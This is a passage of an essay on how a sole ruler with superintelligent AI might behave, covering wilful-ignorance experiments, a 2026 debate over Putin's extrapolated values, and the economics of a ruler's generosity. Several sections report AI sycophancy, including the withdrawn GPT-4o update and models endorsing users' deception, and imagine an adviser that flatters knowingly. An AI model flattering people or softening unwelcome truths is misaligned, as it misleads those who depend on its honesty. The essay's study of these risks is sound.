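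Moral conversion seems to me only partly like this. The adviser can describe in detail what the converted ruler would do, such as perhaps freeing the servants, giving away the palace and holding elections. But the unconverted ruler can't grasp why this would come to seem worth it. Paul suggests that people who face such choices may reasonably choose for the sake of discovering who they would become, a reason that might tempt an immortal who had tried everything else.

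It wouldn't help the adviser much to simulate the converted man and ask him about the change. He would say that he had never seen things so clearly, but a recruit to a cult says the same. Most processes that change people's values leave them pleased with the change, so their approval is weak evidence that they have learned something rather than merely become different.

Suppose everyone who spends a winter at a certain monastery comes away believing that love for particular people is an illusion. If moral realism is true, there is a fact about whether they are right, and a ruler who stays away may never learn it. If what is good for him instead depends on what he would want after ideal reflection, we need to know whether ideal reflection includes the winter at the monastery. Only his own attitudes could settle that, and they may be too confused to do so. If they are, he isn't clearly making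 a mistake by staying away.

He could ask whether the monks might have used the same methods to convince their guests of the opposite. He loses nothing by declining if hunger and sleepless nights convinced them, but he has less of an excuse if the arguments did. This test isn't decisive, though, since parents would have come to love whichever child they had, and few regard their love as brainwashing.

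A cautious ruler might adopt the new values for a month, change back, and then use a record of that month to decide whether to adopt them again. This would protect him from sudden disasters. But he would judge the record by his old values, which he had meant to question.

### One click away

Economists have studied wilful ignorance with a game in which one player is called the dictator. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, let each dictator choose between two options. Option A paid the dictator $6 and an anonymous stranger $1, while option B paid them $5 each. When dictators could see all the payments, 74 percent gave up a dollar and chose B.

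Other dictators could see only their own payments. They knew there was an even chance that the stranger's payments were the other way round, in which case A was better for both players. They could find out for free by clicking a button. Spiekermann reports that 44 percent didn't click, and 86 percent of those took the $6. Among the dictators who clicked and found that their interests conflicted with the stranger's, only 25 percent took it.

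By Good's reasoning, anyone willing to give up a dollar so that a stranger gets four more should click. Dana, Weber and Kuang concluded that many people are fair in the open version mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. Spiekermann mentions a kinder explanation he had proposed with Arne Weiss. Some people may sincerely believe that fairness requires a sacrifice only when they know it will help, and that uncertainty makes it acceptable to look after themselves.

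The basic result has held up well. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment on *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed it in a double-blind experiment, which matters here because a sole ruler answers to nobody. In *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), Linh Vu and colleagues combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. They found that 40 percent avoided information they could easily have had, and that altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants had this choice than when they received the information automatically. The share who stayed ignorant varied widely, from 16 to 73 percent in fourteen published studies that Grossman and Hua reviewed in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (2025).

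People may even use ignorance most against those they would otherwise treat best. In *Moral wiggle room and group favoritism among political partisans*, Robbett, Walsh and Matthews paired American partisans. Hiding the partner's payments increased selfish choices by about 21 percentage points when the partner supported the other party, and by about 32 points when the partner supported the same party. A ruler's fondness for his own people might therefore protect them less than it seems.

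### Excuses, inattention and hard choices

These results don't show that everyone who stays ignorant wants an excuse. A dictator who hasn't looked has no reason to take $5 instead of $6, so people who skip the button for any reason will look selfish. Tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026) tried to separate the reasons in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making* by giving the same people three kinds of choice.

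In one, participants divided money between themselves and a charity. In another, they chose between a fair and an efficient way of dividing money between two charities, so they had nothing to gain from an excuse. In the last, one option was better for one charity and made no difference to the other, so there was no hard choice to avoid. The share who stayed ignorant was 22.5 percent when their own money was at stake, 20.4 percent when they had to balance two charities and 13.5 percent when the choice was easy. The difference between the first two figures was not statistically significant.

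Only about 41 percent of the people who stayed ignorant when their own money was at stake did so in that situation alone, as we would expect of someone looking for an excuse. About 19 percent also stayed ignorant when they had to balance two charities, and a third did so in all three situations, which looks more like inattention. Roughly half of the 41 percent had been generous when all the payments were visible, and most of the rest were selfish either way. So only about a fifth of those who stayed ignorant behaved like people who would have done right if they had known, and who deliberately avoided finding out.

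But in the studies that Vu and colleagues combined, people who chose to see the information gave more than people who received it automatically. In *Reluctant altruism* (2025), Vu and Molho take this to suggest that people who look want to do right, and that at least some of those who don't look want an excuse. I think both motives play a role, but nobody has yet determined in what proportions.

The ruler's motive matters because each one has a different remedy. If he hasn't looked into his servants' welfare because he isn't paying attention, an adviser can bring it up again next week. If he can't bear to choose between the servants and the humans who depend on them, the adviser can look for a policy that is good for both. If he wants an excuse, the reminders will annoy him and he may tell the adviser to stop.

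### From a dollar to a galaxy

A dollar is very different from a palace with ten million servants, and the differences don't all support the same conclusion.

Grossman and Hua report that people avoid information less when being fair requires them to give up less. If the ruler could replace his servants with machines that feel nothing, and never notice the difference, he would have little reason to avoid asking whether he treats his servants rightly. He would have much more reason to avoid asking whether anyone should have his power, because if the answer were no, being fair would mean giving up his rule, and no amount of wealth could spare him that loss.

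The lack of an audience probably matters less than one might expect. Catherine Molho and colleagues ran a version of the game with 7,978 people for *Guilt drives prosociality across 20 countries* (2025). People everywhere tended to be less generous, by an average of 20 percentage points, when they could avoid the information. Making their choices visible to strangers had almost no effect. This suggests that guilt motivates generosity in such games more than shame does, and absolute power doesn't obviously remove guilt. But Molho adds that an audience might have a much stronger effect if it could track someone's reputation and act on it, and a sole ruler has no such audience.

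The game also ends within minutes, while the ruler can ask about the servants for as long as he lives. If he had a 1 percent chance of asking each year, he would have only about a 0.7 percent chance of going five hundred years without asking. But I doubt the chance would stay constant. A bad answer in the first year would mean he had made a mistake, but after five hundred years it would mean he had wronged ten million minds all that time, and he would have far more reason to avoid hearing it.

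Perhaps the most important difference is what people avoid learning. The button reveals how much the stranger gets, which is a consequence, while the ruler may know all the consequences and still not know whether they are wrong. Spiekermann describes an experiment by James Konow (2000) that comes closer to the ruler's case. People worked in pairs and each stuffed ten envelopes, but one member of each pair, the dictator, earned 55 to 75 cents an envelope and the other earned 25 to 45. Everyone knew that the rates were arbitrary. The dictators then divided the joint earnings and kept 59 percent on average, though both had done the same work.

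Konow next asked the dictators to divide the earnings of two *other* people in exactly the same position. This time the dictators had nothing to gain. Yet 39 percent of them, excluding those whose choices didn't fit the theory at all, still favoured the person with the higher rate. People who had never had to divide their own earnings split the money equally. It seems that some of the dictators had persuaded themselves of a principle that suited them and then sincerely applied it to strangers, though they may instead have sympathised with the person who resembled them, as Spiekermann concedes. None of them had to refuse any information to do this. A ruler who has kept digital servants for years may likewise come to believe sincerely that a good life for a digital mind is one of service.

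People may not bother with excuses when they don't think they are breaking a rule. *No Moral Wiggle Room in an Experimental Corruption Game* looked for the same effect among people who could take bribes and did not find it. The paper points out that in some settings taking the largest bribe may not count as a serious wrong, so nobody needs an excuse for it. Similarly, a ruler who thought the world was rightfully his might be happy to learn everything he was doing to it.

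### Does the ruler have to ask for flattery?

Seth Herd is more hopeful about the adviser. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, he argues that the ruler would probably have to ask for flattery. People mostly deceive themselves unconsciously, so they don't remember doing it, but an order such as "Soften your framings" is "an explicit act he won't forget performing". Herd accepts that a ruler could deliberately blind himself, but he thinks this would be an act of weakness that is unlikely in the sort of person who seizes power.

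The experiments support part of this. Grossman (2014) varied what happened if participants did nothing. Ignorance was most common when it was the default, much rarer when participants had to choose between looking and not looking, and rarer still when they would see the information unless they asked not to. People apparently find ignorance a better excuse when they haven't had to arrange it. A ruler whose adviser told him the truth unless he forbade it would be in the same position as the participants who had to ask not to see the information.

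However, Grossman and Hua note that high levels of ignorance can persist even when people have to choose it actively. Vu and Molho cite work by Grossman and Joël van der Weele that helps explain why. Choosing ignorance may slightly damage a person's opinion of himself, but he can still tell himself that he would have behaved well if he had known. So the ruler might remember giving the order and not be much troubled by it, or he might remember it as something else, such as a request for some peace during a difficult year.

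Herd's argument also covers only some of the ways a ruler can avoid an answer. Unlike softening the adviser or editing oneself, never asking isn't a deliberate act, and a ruler who reasons from assumptions he has never questioned may not know he is avoiding anything. Herd allows that a ruler could surround himself with flatterers and never ask his AI for the truth.

There isn't much evidence that people who seize power would be strong enough to face uncomfortable moral truths. In the experiment by tho Pesch and colleagues, people who scored lower on concern for others and on a trait called honesty-humility were more likely to stay ignorant about what the charity would get. The participants were ordinary people, but if the pattern holds for rulers, it counts against Herd. A completely callous ruler might be an exception. About 19 percent of the participants took the money whether or not the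 charity's share was hidden, and people like that have no need to avoid the truth, because it doesn't change what they do.

Today's AI systems flatter people without being asked. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become too agreeable. The company said it had given too much weight to users' short-term reactions in training. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, by Myra Cheng and colleagues, reported later that year on tests of eleven leading models. The models endorsed what users had done about 50 percent more than other people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people who got flattering answers about a personal conflict became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated the flattering answers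 as better and trusted the model more.

Herd agrees that current AI is highly sycophantic and says near-future systems will be too, but he expects the problem to shrink before AI is powerful enough to take over the world. An AI that can invent new technology has to be good at telling truth from wishful thinking, so he finds it hard to imagine a superintelligence that flatters without knowing it. This is plausible, but a superintelligence could also flatter knowingly, as courtiers usually do. An adviser that had learned to please the ruler could still have a fully accurate picture of the world, and the ruler would not remember ever ordering it to flatter him. The people in Cheng's experiments chose flattering answers because those answers seemed better to them, and a ruler could easily select his adviser in the same way.

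Herd concedes much of this in a footnote. He says that leaders tend to collect flatterers and that people avoid those who raise painful questions. He expects that leaders will, for the same reason, explicitly tell their AI to be sycophantic. He treats these as reasons to expect a ruler's views to stay fairly fixed in the short term, but admits it is hard to predict how someone with absolute power would change over centuries.

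If the adviser starts out honest, the ruler's best protection may be an order he gives early, while he still has little to hide. He could tell it to bring him, every year and without being asked, the strongest reason to think he is doing something terrible. Vu and Molho describe an experiment in which people who usually avoided witnessing unfairness tended to punish it once they were made to watch, so an unwelcome report might well move a ruler who would never have requested it. He could cancel the order at any time, but he would then be knowingly choosing to stop hearing the truth, which Herd thinks he would find hard.

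## Vladimir Putin after ideal reflection: the 2026 dispute over a bad ruler's deeper values

Suppose a bad ruler heard everything he had been avoiding, could learn any fact he liked, became much wiser, and could think for as long as he wanted with nobody threatening him. Would he still want terrible things? In April 2026 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, answered in a post called *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*. "CEV" here means Putin's extrapolated volition, or what he would want after this kind of reflection. A reply posted there on 6 May 2026 argued that many people's extrapolated volitions are probably bad, and that Putin's could easily be one of them.

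### What Habryka claims

Habryka thinks Putin has done terrible things and probably lacks important parts of a good moral compass. But he thinks a future shaped by the values Putin would hold after ideal reflection would probably be pretty good, and much better than an empty future or one shaped by inhuman values. His examples of inhuman values are those that a random non-human mammal, or a current language model such as Claude or ChatGPT, would arrive at if it developed without human supervision. He would still prefer his own values to Putin's.

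Habryka doesn't assume moral realism. He expects most animals and AI systems to end up with values very far from ours, however wise they became, and he allows that humans might end up far from one another too. He only expects the vast majority of people, including those we call evil, to want a world full of happy, fulfilled beings whose stories are interesting in the way human stories are. He points out that Putin has friends and probably people he loves. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a much higher standard, so a future worth 5 percent of the best possible one would disappoint them even though it would prove Habryka right.

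The comparison matters to Habryka because some people want America to race ahead with AI so that China can't build an AI that serves Xi Jinping. If racing makes humans more likely to lose control of AI, whether the race is worth the risk depends on whether a future shaped by Xi's values would be worse than one shaped by no human's values. Habryka makes an exception for anyone who seizes the future by putting everybody else in danger. It might be right to commit to destroying everything rather than let such a person have it, because otherwise people would have a reason to try to seize it.

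In the comments he said he was more than 90 percent confident about Putin. At 90 percent, Putin's rule would be a better bet than an empty future only if the bad outcomes were less than nine times as bad as the good ones were good. Thane Ruthenis, the first commenter to object, said he didn't know how Putin's values would turn out, but he thought the bad possibilities were so bad that he would prefer extinction.

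### Selection for competence

Habryka accepts that evil people are more likely than others to reach the top of an autocracy, but he thinks most of the selection is for competence. He measures selection in bits, and each bit halves the number of candidates. Picking one ruler from Russia's roughly 144 million people takes about 27 bits. Habryka guesses Putin is more evil than about 90 percent of people, which accounts for only 3.3 bits and leaves almost 24 for competence, luck and everything else. He also notes that nations nearly always consider their enemies' leaders evil and their own leaders just, so we should expect to overestimate how evil foreign rulers are.

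One commenter objected that competence and evil are hard to separate in a ruler, because the relevant skill is stopping rivals from combining against you. Stalin's paranoia was how he prevented a palace coup. The May reply adds that people seeking power often have to choose between hurting someone and losing an opportunity, which puts kind people at a disadvantage. Someone responded to that reply that being willing to hurt people is different from enjoying it, just as baseball players have to run but the people who love running aren't necessarily the best players. Sadists may even do worse than other ruthless people, since they make bad allies. This is a good answer to the worry about sadism, but a merely callous ruler could also waste the future or fill it with suffering.

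The personalities of real autocrats are some evidence of how strong the selection is, but the two sides disagree much more about ordinary people. Suppose people who would still value cruelty after reflection are ten times as likely as anyone else to become sole ruler. If they make up 1 percent of the population, the chance that the ruler is one of them is 0.01 × 10 / (0.01 × 10 + 0.99), or about 9 percent. A commenter on the May reply started from roughly 1 percent and reached a similar figure. The reply's guess is that between 5 and 50 percent of people value the suffering of others for its own sake, which would make the ruler's chance between 34 and 91 percent. Nobody in the exchange had data to support these guesses.

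### Cruelty as part of the job

Many of the cruel things that dictators do help them stay in power. Habryka takes this idea from *The Dictator's Handbook*, by the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith. A ruler who depends on a small group of supporters has to buy them off, crush his rivals and keep everybody else down, whatever he would prefer. Habryka is fairly sure that Putin doesn't love faking elections or getting rid of disloyal generals. He probably loves being admired, but his admirers don't have to suffer for that. A sole ruler has no rivals to crush, so on this view much of his cruelty should stop.

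Ruthenis replied that plenty of people enjoy having power over others, and that terrorising someone gives a different thrill from being admired. Another commenter knew people who had won scholarships for their "leadership potential" and who boasted of being cold-blooded killers in business and amateur sport. A third suggested that people who have to be ruthless for long enough come to value ruthlessness, and will defend it when they no longer need it. Habryka thought reflection would work against this, because people get bored and try not to give weight to accidents of their own history. That seems right about someone who sees his ruthlessness as an accident, but someone who is proud of it may consider it his best quality.

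If a tyrant wants the *feeling* of power, a superintelligence could give it to him without any victims. One commenter proposed testing this by asking whether he would still want power if it stopped feeling good. People stop watching a film they aren't enjoying, but parents keep looking after a baby even when they are miserable. The commenter thought dominating others was more like watching a film, though he wasn't confident enough to risk the world on it. Habryka rejected this argument, even though it supported his position. He said the same reasoning would turn every desire into a desire for pleasant feelings, and he expected most people to refuse a life of artificial pleasure. By that reasoning, a tyrant who wants real people to fear him would probably refuse a simulation too.

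### The ideal cow

A ruler might also cause suffering as a by-product of something else he wants, as farmers do now. Habryka thinks good enough technology would end this. The ideal cow for producing meat would be an unconscious heap of fat and muscle cells growing by themselves, or more likely something like a factory. Animals probably suffer because suffering was useful in their evolution, and a mind designed from scratch for another purpose wouldn't need it. If some suffering remained, a ruler who cared even slightly would use the few resources needed to get rid of it.

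One commenter pointed out that Habryka applies this argument only to bad things. If the most efficient admirer can't suffer, it presumably can't be happy either, so a ruler who wanted only admiration would get a universe of machines that feel nothing, which would be no better than an empty one. For the future to be good, the ruler has to want other people to be happy for their own sake, including a great many he will never meet. Putin's friendships are some evidence that he can care about other people, but not that he would care about trillions of strangers.

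The ruler might also want something that requires suffering. If he loves real wilderness and doesn't mind what happens to its animals, he could cover a million planets with forests full of hungry predators. Suffering might also happen to be useful to him. A commenter on David Althaus's post *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* imagined that causing AI systems pain might be the best way to make them obedient, in which case a ruler would need to care about them more than slightly to spare them. Both cases are possible answers to Habryka's question of why anybody would create huge numbers of beings he was indifferent to.

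### Deliberate cruelty

None of this helps if the ruler wants people to suffer. Habryka agrees that a ruler who took pleasure in the full depth of other people's pain would be a hard case for him, but he thinks such people are extremely rare, even among the leaders of authoritarian states. He puts the chance that Putin is one of them at about 3 percent, and says that reports of such cruelty almost always turn out to be propaganda when he looks into them. Others accused him of ignoring well-documented cases. One described groups who blackmail children online into hurting themselves and tell one another how much they enjoy it.

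Such people might not change on reflection. Althaus notes that some people with sadistic urges would get rid of them if they could, while others approve of their urges and see empathy as weakness. A commenter on Habryka's post expected a reflective sadist to find as much beauty and variety in cruelty as others find in art, to keep inventing new kinds of cruelty, and to want his loved ones to enjoy them too.

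Althaus worries more about deliberate cruelty than about ordinary selfishness, because better technology gives people more of whatever they ultimately want. It makes it easier both to avoid accidental harm and to inflict intended harm. Others can also bargain with selfish people. Someone who runs painful AI systems because they are slightly cheaper might switch to painless ones for a small payment, but a sadist would have to give up the suffering he wanted. This difference matters less under a sole ruler, since nobody else has much to offer him.

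### One enemy or a trillion copies

Putin may hate some people enough to want them to suffer forever. Habryka calls this the strongest argument he has heard against his view. He replies that hatred is usually directed at particular people. A ruler who hated Bob could keep him on the old Earth and torture him for eternity, and could do the same to thousands of other enemies. This would be horrible, but it would use few resources, so the rest of the universe could still be full of happy people. To do more harm, the ruler would have to make trillions of new copies of Bob, and Habryka thinks few people would see any point in that.

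A commenter thought this made hatred sound too reasonable. Someone obsessed with Bob might torture him as much as possible and then be furious that he wasn't suffering more. Making a second Bob would be the only thing that felt like hurting him further, and no number of Bobs would be enough. Habryka replied that this sounded like a compulsion the person would be glad to lose. The commenter agreed that some people would be, but said that another person might notice that letting go of his hatred would mean less pain for Bob, and take care to reflect in a way that protected the hatred.

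Ruthenis worried instead that kindness might not grow with resources either. A selfish ruler might save nearly all the universe's resources to prolong his own life, and keep only a small circle of people who live and die as he pleases. Suppose, for illustration, that he torments a thousand enemies. If a trillion other people live happily elsewhere, about one person in a billion is in torment. If there are only nine thousand courtiers besides the enemies, the share is one in ten. Habryka answered that nearly everybody wants children and wants their children to have children, which would fill the universe in time. But a ruler who never dies has less need of heirs, and he might see trillions of descendants as a danger to his position.

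One commenter would choose no future at all over a new paradise in which one person was tortured for as long as physics allows. Habryka asked someone with similar views whether they would refuse a wonderful life that included a tenth of a second of torture every ten thousand years. That person objected that endless torture may be worse than the same number of separate moments of torture, and that we may not be able to add up what is good across different times and people. This is a disagreement about ethics, so learning more about Putin wouldn't settle it.

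### Hell without God

A religious ruler might want unbelievers to burn because he thinks God does. Habryka expects reflection to help, because true beliefs are so useful that nearly everybody with an intact mind would choose to have them. If the ruler learned that there was no God, he would lose his reason for wanting anyone in hell. Ruthenis was less sure, because after a lifetime of belief the ruler may simply think it just that the wicked suffer, and his wish could then survive the loss of his faith. Another commenter added that a ruler with this much power is practically a god, so he could punish unbelievers himself.

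*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* offers some evidence of how common such wishes are. Althaus and his co-authors surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries and analysed the answers of the 1,084 who met their criteria for inclusion. They asked whether we should create hell, if it didn't exist, to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. Participants counted as serious cases if they agreed, answered "forever" when asked separately how long the worst people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1 percent of humanity deserved this. Between 11 and 14 percent of participants met all three conditions in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and between 19 and 25 percent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Most people in Britain and China are atheists or agnostics, so people can apparently want a hell without believing in God.

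The survey is weak evidence against Habryka, because his claim is about what people would want after reflection, and people who fill in online surveys for money do very little of it. Many participants also contradicted themselves from one question to the next, and Althaus and his co-authors hope that few of them would act on their answers. But the survey makes it harder to say that only a few terrible people have such wishes before reflection.

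Habryka also thinks that fanatics rarely hold power, because a competitive job requires a mind that mostly works. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives historical evidence against this. Althaus and his co-authors judge that fanatical ideology was a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, including those of Hitler, Stalin and Mao, who were all competent enough to take over large countries. They also think fanatics may care more than other people about scale. If so, a ruler like Hitler, who wanted a thousand-year Reich, might not be satisfied with one Bob.

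Habryka says in the comments that this kind of writing reminds him of true-crime podcasts, which make everybody sound more depraved than they are. He points out that most people give up fanatical beliefs, or hold them much less fiercely, once the people around them stop agreeing. This is a reasonable point about followers, and Althaus and his co-authors also say that many fanatics can reform. It is less reassuring about a sole ruler, who chooses the people around him.

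### Which comes first, knowledge or self-control?

The May reply uses Hitler to argue that the result of reflection may depend on the order of its steps. If Hitler first gained a perfect understanding of economics, sociology and psychology, he might realise that the things he blamed on the Jews had other causes, and give up his antisemitism in embarrassment. If he instead first gained complete control over his own mind, he might notice that his values could drift as he learned more, and make his Nazi ideals permanent before he learned anything that would undermine them.

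One commenter thought the second Hitler would be making a mistake by his own standards, because if he hated Jews only because he thought they caused Germany's problems, he would have no reason to make sure the hatred survived if that belief turned out to be false. The reply was that he might also just enjoy feeling superior to somebody. Another commenter thought that anyone with a superintelligence would at least ask its opinion before permanently changing himself, though asking would help only if he were willing to hear the answer.

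A third response was that a Hitler who seals off his beliefs hasn't completed the process, because he has arranged not to learn more. This may be a sensible definition of extrapolated volition, but the real Hitler would be just as likely to fix his values on his first day in power.

### Defining one person's extrapolated volition

The idea of coherent extrapolated volition comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who meant it as a goal for a very advanced AI. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI would work out what everyone now alive would want if, among other things, they knew themselves perfectly and had more self-control. It would act on these wishes only to the extent that most people's wishes agreed.

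Some commenters objected to Habryka using the term for one man, since "coherent" refers mainly to combining the wishes of many people. The distinction matters because nobody else's wishes can cancel Putin's if the AI extrapolates only his. If it combined everybody's wishes, his wish to torture Bob would probably be overridden, since few other people share it and Bob opposes it.

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) allows for one person's wishes to come out in more than one way, which he calls "spread". For example, there may be a 30 percent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can predict. If the order of Hitler's reflection is one of these things, his extrapolated volition is a range of possible answers, some kind and some monstrous. The commenter who brought up this passage thought the paper left open how much weight each answer should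 get. So "Hitler's extrapolated volition is bad" might be neither true nor false until somebody decides how to weigh the answers.

Much more ordinary desires have the same problem. A commenter on Habryka's post described someone who loves the feeling of heat in his mouth and doesn't know that spices and high temperatures both cause it. When he finds out, he could decide that he values one of them, both or neither. The commenter thought we should leave that choice to him. That seems fair for a taste in food, but the same approach would let Putin choose how to resolve his feelings about Ukrainians.

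Another critic objected that nobody has defined the process precisely, so we can't rule out that it would drive a person mad or produce nonsense. A real dictator would also have to accept our version of it rather than another. Habryka replied that a faulty process gives no reason to expect Putin to turn out worse than anybody else. This is true, but he also claims that Putin's values would be better than nothing, and a faulty process might well produce something worse than nothing.

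Several of the disagreements are about facts. Psychologists could in principle find out how many people enjoy cruelty for its own sake, whether people who lose their faith also lose their wish to see sinners punished, and whether people who suddenly become rich and safe start to care about more strangers. Habryka suggested a survey on whether people would want to keep false beliefs. But no survey could settle whether a man who refuses to learn something counts as having reflected, or which of two orders of learning is right, because those are choices about what "extrapolated" means. The man who protects his hatred of Bob raises both kinds of question, since we would need to know how many people are like him and whether ideal reflection allows what he does.

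### What he would want and what he would do

Another commenter, Zach Stein-Perlman, thought that if Putin had all the power, the likely result would be something "much dumber" than what Putin would want after reflection. He thought Putin might not listen to an AI that told him strange things or implied that he was a bad person. Habryka agreed that most of the ways Putin could come to rule the world would go much worse than the scenario in Habryka's post, which assumes that Putin has a powerful AI that really serves him.

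Given such an AI, Habryka found it hard to believe that Putin would stay as he is. Putin understands the value of intelligence and information, he probably doesn't want to die, and he could improve himself as slowly as he liked over centuries. He would almost have to try to avoid becoming wiser. But as somebody replied, Putin could become far more intelligent without ever reconsidering his values. Althaus quotes Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, making a similar point about a believer who builds an AI to promote his religion and doesn't want it to help him question that religion. Such a man has little reason to tell his AI to work out what he would want after reflection and act on that instead.

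The gap between what a ruler would want and what he would do also affects Habryka's comparison with AI. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that future AI systems will probably live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would. Current models are already nicer, more patient and more honest than most people, though Davidson worries that training them to do more paid work could make them less nice. One participant in *Dialogue*, a conversation about whether AI systems can grasp what goodness is, suggests that the best recent models already have. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Davidson's piece recalled that most people who had discussed the question earlier thought a human takeover would be better on average.

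Davidson mostly compares how humans and AI systems behave, while Habryka compares what they would value after ideal reflection. Both could be right. A polite and honest AI might develop very strange values if it thought for a million years, and Putin might develop excellent values through ideal reflection but never begin it.

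## A ruler with nothing to fear and more than he can use

A sole ruler might treat people well without ever reflecting on his values. He would be richer than anyone has ever been and nobody could harm him, which some writers think would lead even a fairly selfish man to behave decently. Once he had everything he wanted for himself, he could help others without giving up anything he would miss. And if past rulers were cruel mostly because they were afraid or wanted something their subjects had, a ruler without fears or needs would have little reason to be cruel.

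### Keeping a million out of a trillion

MacAskill and Moorhouse explain the argument from abundance in their Forethought essay, though they doubt it proves much. A person's second house improves his life less than the first, and his tenth hardly improves it at all. But if he cares about sick children, curing the tenth child may matter to him as much as curing the first. So as he gets richer, he should eventually prefer to spend his next dollar on other people rather than on himself.

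In a note to the Forethought essay they write this as *U*(*x*, *y*) = *f*(*x*) + *y*, where *x* is what a person spends on himself, *y* is what he spends on others, and *f* rises more and more slowly. For a made-up example, let the ruler's utility be

ln(*s*) + *a*/1,000,000,

where *s* is what he spends on himself and *a* is what he spends on others. An extra unit spent on himself adds 1/*s*, which shrinks as *s* grows. An extra unit spent on others always adds one millionth. He therefore spends only on himself until *s* reaches one million, and after that he gives everything away.

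With half a million units, this man gives away nothing. With two million he gives away half, and with a trillion he keeps one million and gives away the rest. His values are the same throughout, but anyone who knew him when he had half a million would have thought him completely selfish. Even if he cared a thousand times less about other people, he would keep a billion units and give away 99.9 percent of his trillion.

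Seth Herd makes the same point in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* when he asks, "how many galaxies can one person enjoy alone?" A ruler with a superintelligent AI could make everybody rich just by telling the AI to do it.

Scott Alexander offered a cheerful version of this idea in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, an Astral Codex Ten post for well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear ending up in a "permanent underclass". He noted that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10 percent of his wealth, and joked that at worst these readers would own a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

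Alexander later decided that he had got the tone wrong, and gave the arithmetic in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415*. If the economy grows a hundredfold, 1 percent of all wealth is enough to keep everyone as well off as they are today. If it grows a millionfold, 0.0001 percent is enough. Americans already redistribute about 2 percent of income through charity and 25 percent through government. Under a sole ruler nobody could vote for the 25 percent, so redistribution would depend on what the ruler chose to give. Alexander was addressing only the fear of being poor, and he regards rule by a tiny group as a serious threat to freedom and democracy.

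### Wanting more shrines

The ruler in the example gives so much away because his wishes for himself level off while his wishes for others don't. But some selfish wishes never level off. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a person might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or want as many blissful copies of himself as possible. He might also collect galaxies for the sake of having them, or want more and more shrines to his own image.

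Suppose the ruler's utility is *s*/500,000 + *a*/1,000,000. A unit spent on himself now always adds twice as much as a unit spent on others, so he gives nothing away, however rich he becomes.

A more believable ruler would have several wishes. He might value his own comfort at ln(*s*), his shrines at *h*/500,000, where *h* is what he spends on them, and other people at *a*/1,000,000, as before. He would spend half a million units on comfort and the rest on shrines. He cares about others as much as the generous ruler did, but they get nothing because he values each unit spent on shrines twice as much. In models like these, enormous wealth goes to the wishes that level off most slowly, and if several never level off, the strongest of them gets whatever is left.

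MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that if anyone deliberately chose how to use the universe's resources, most would go to wishes that take vast resources to satisfy. But they object that these wishes may not be altruistic, and that even altruistic wishes may have the wrong aim. A devout ruler might want as many worshippers as possible, and an environmentalist as many untouched planets. Either might live in one room, take nothing more for himself, and still create a future with little value.

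A sole ruler would lack one selfish motive, the wish to own more galaxy-sized artworks than a rival, because he has no rivals. But he may want a longer life so badly that he saves nearly everything for himself, as Ruthenis feared.

### What billionaires do with their money

Billionaires are the nearest thing we have to a test. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse put billionaires' combined wealth at about $16 trillion. If that earns 5 percent a year after inflation, billionaires could spend $800 billion a year without getting poorer. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of that amount. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people's wealth has very little to do with the proportion they give, and that within rich countries the wealthy may even give a smaller share.

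The $50 billion is an estimate. People with more than $30 million gave about $190 billion in 2022, and billionaires own roughly a quarter of that group's wealth. If billionaires gave at the same rate as the rest of the group, they gave $40 to $50 billion.

Billionaires reinvest most of the $800 billion rather than spending it. According to a note in the Forethought essay, charity may be 20 to 50 percent of what they spend, which makes them look much more generous. Some may also be investing now to give more later. That is a reasonable plan for someone who will die, but a ruler who never dies could follow it for a very long time without giving anything, because as long as his wealth is growing, he can always give more by waiting another year.

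If billionaires were like the generous ruler in the first example, the richest would give away nearly everything. Their giving looks more like that of someone whose concern for others levels off as fast as his concern for himself. For example, a person with utility ln(*s*) + 0.064 ln(*a*) gives away about 6 percent of his wealth, however rich he is.

A sole ruler like that would give away 60 billion of his trillion units, or 6 percent. That is six times the share that Alexander thinks people would need after hundredfold growth, so it should ease worries about poverty. But the ruler would keep the other 94 percent. If the value of the future grows in proportion to the resources people devote to what is good, his future would score about 0.06, far below the 0.5 that MacAskill and Moorhouse require for a mostly-great future.

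The comparison may be unfair to the ruler. A founder who sells shares to pay for a hospital may lose control of the company, whereas the ruler can give away a galaxy and remain just as powerful. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced technology to give rich people many new ways to spend money on themselves. They say the figures are only weak evidence that much greater wealth wouldn't make people much more generous.

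### Generous to whom?

Herd's essay extends his debate with Vladimir Slepnev, who posts online as cousin_it, about how risky it would be to make powerful AI obey one person or a few. They exchanged private drafts for about a month, revising them in response to each other. They still disagreed when they published the results after about ten rounds.

Slepnev grants that a rich enough ruler could easily spare some territory and resources for his favourite creatures, but asks why we should expect to be those creatures. The ruler could design new ones he liked better, or keep some of us and discard the rest. Herd notes that powerful people usually care for their pets and children. But people who love dogs have also bred them into shapes that make it hard to breathe. A ruler could be generous in the formula's sense, spending nearly everything on others, and still give nothing to the people alive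 when he took power.

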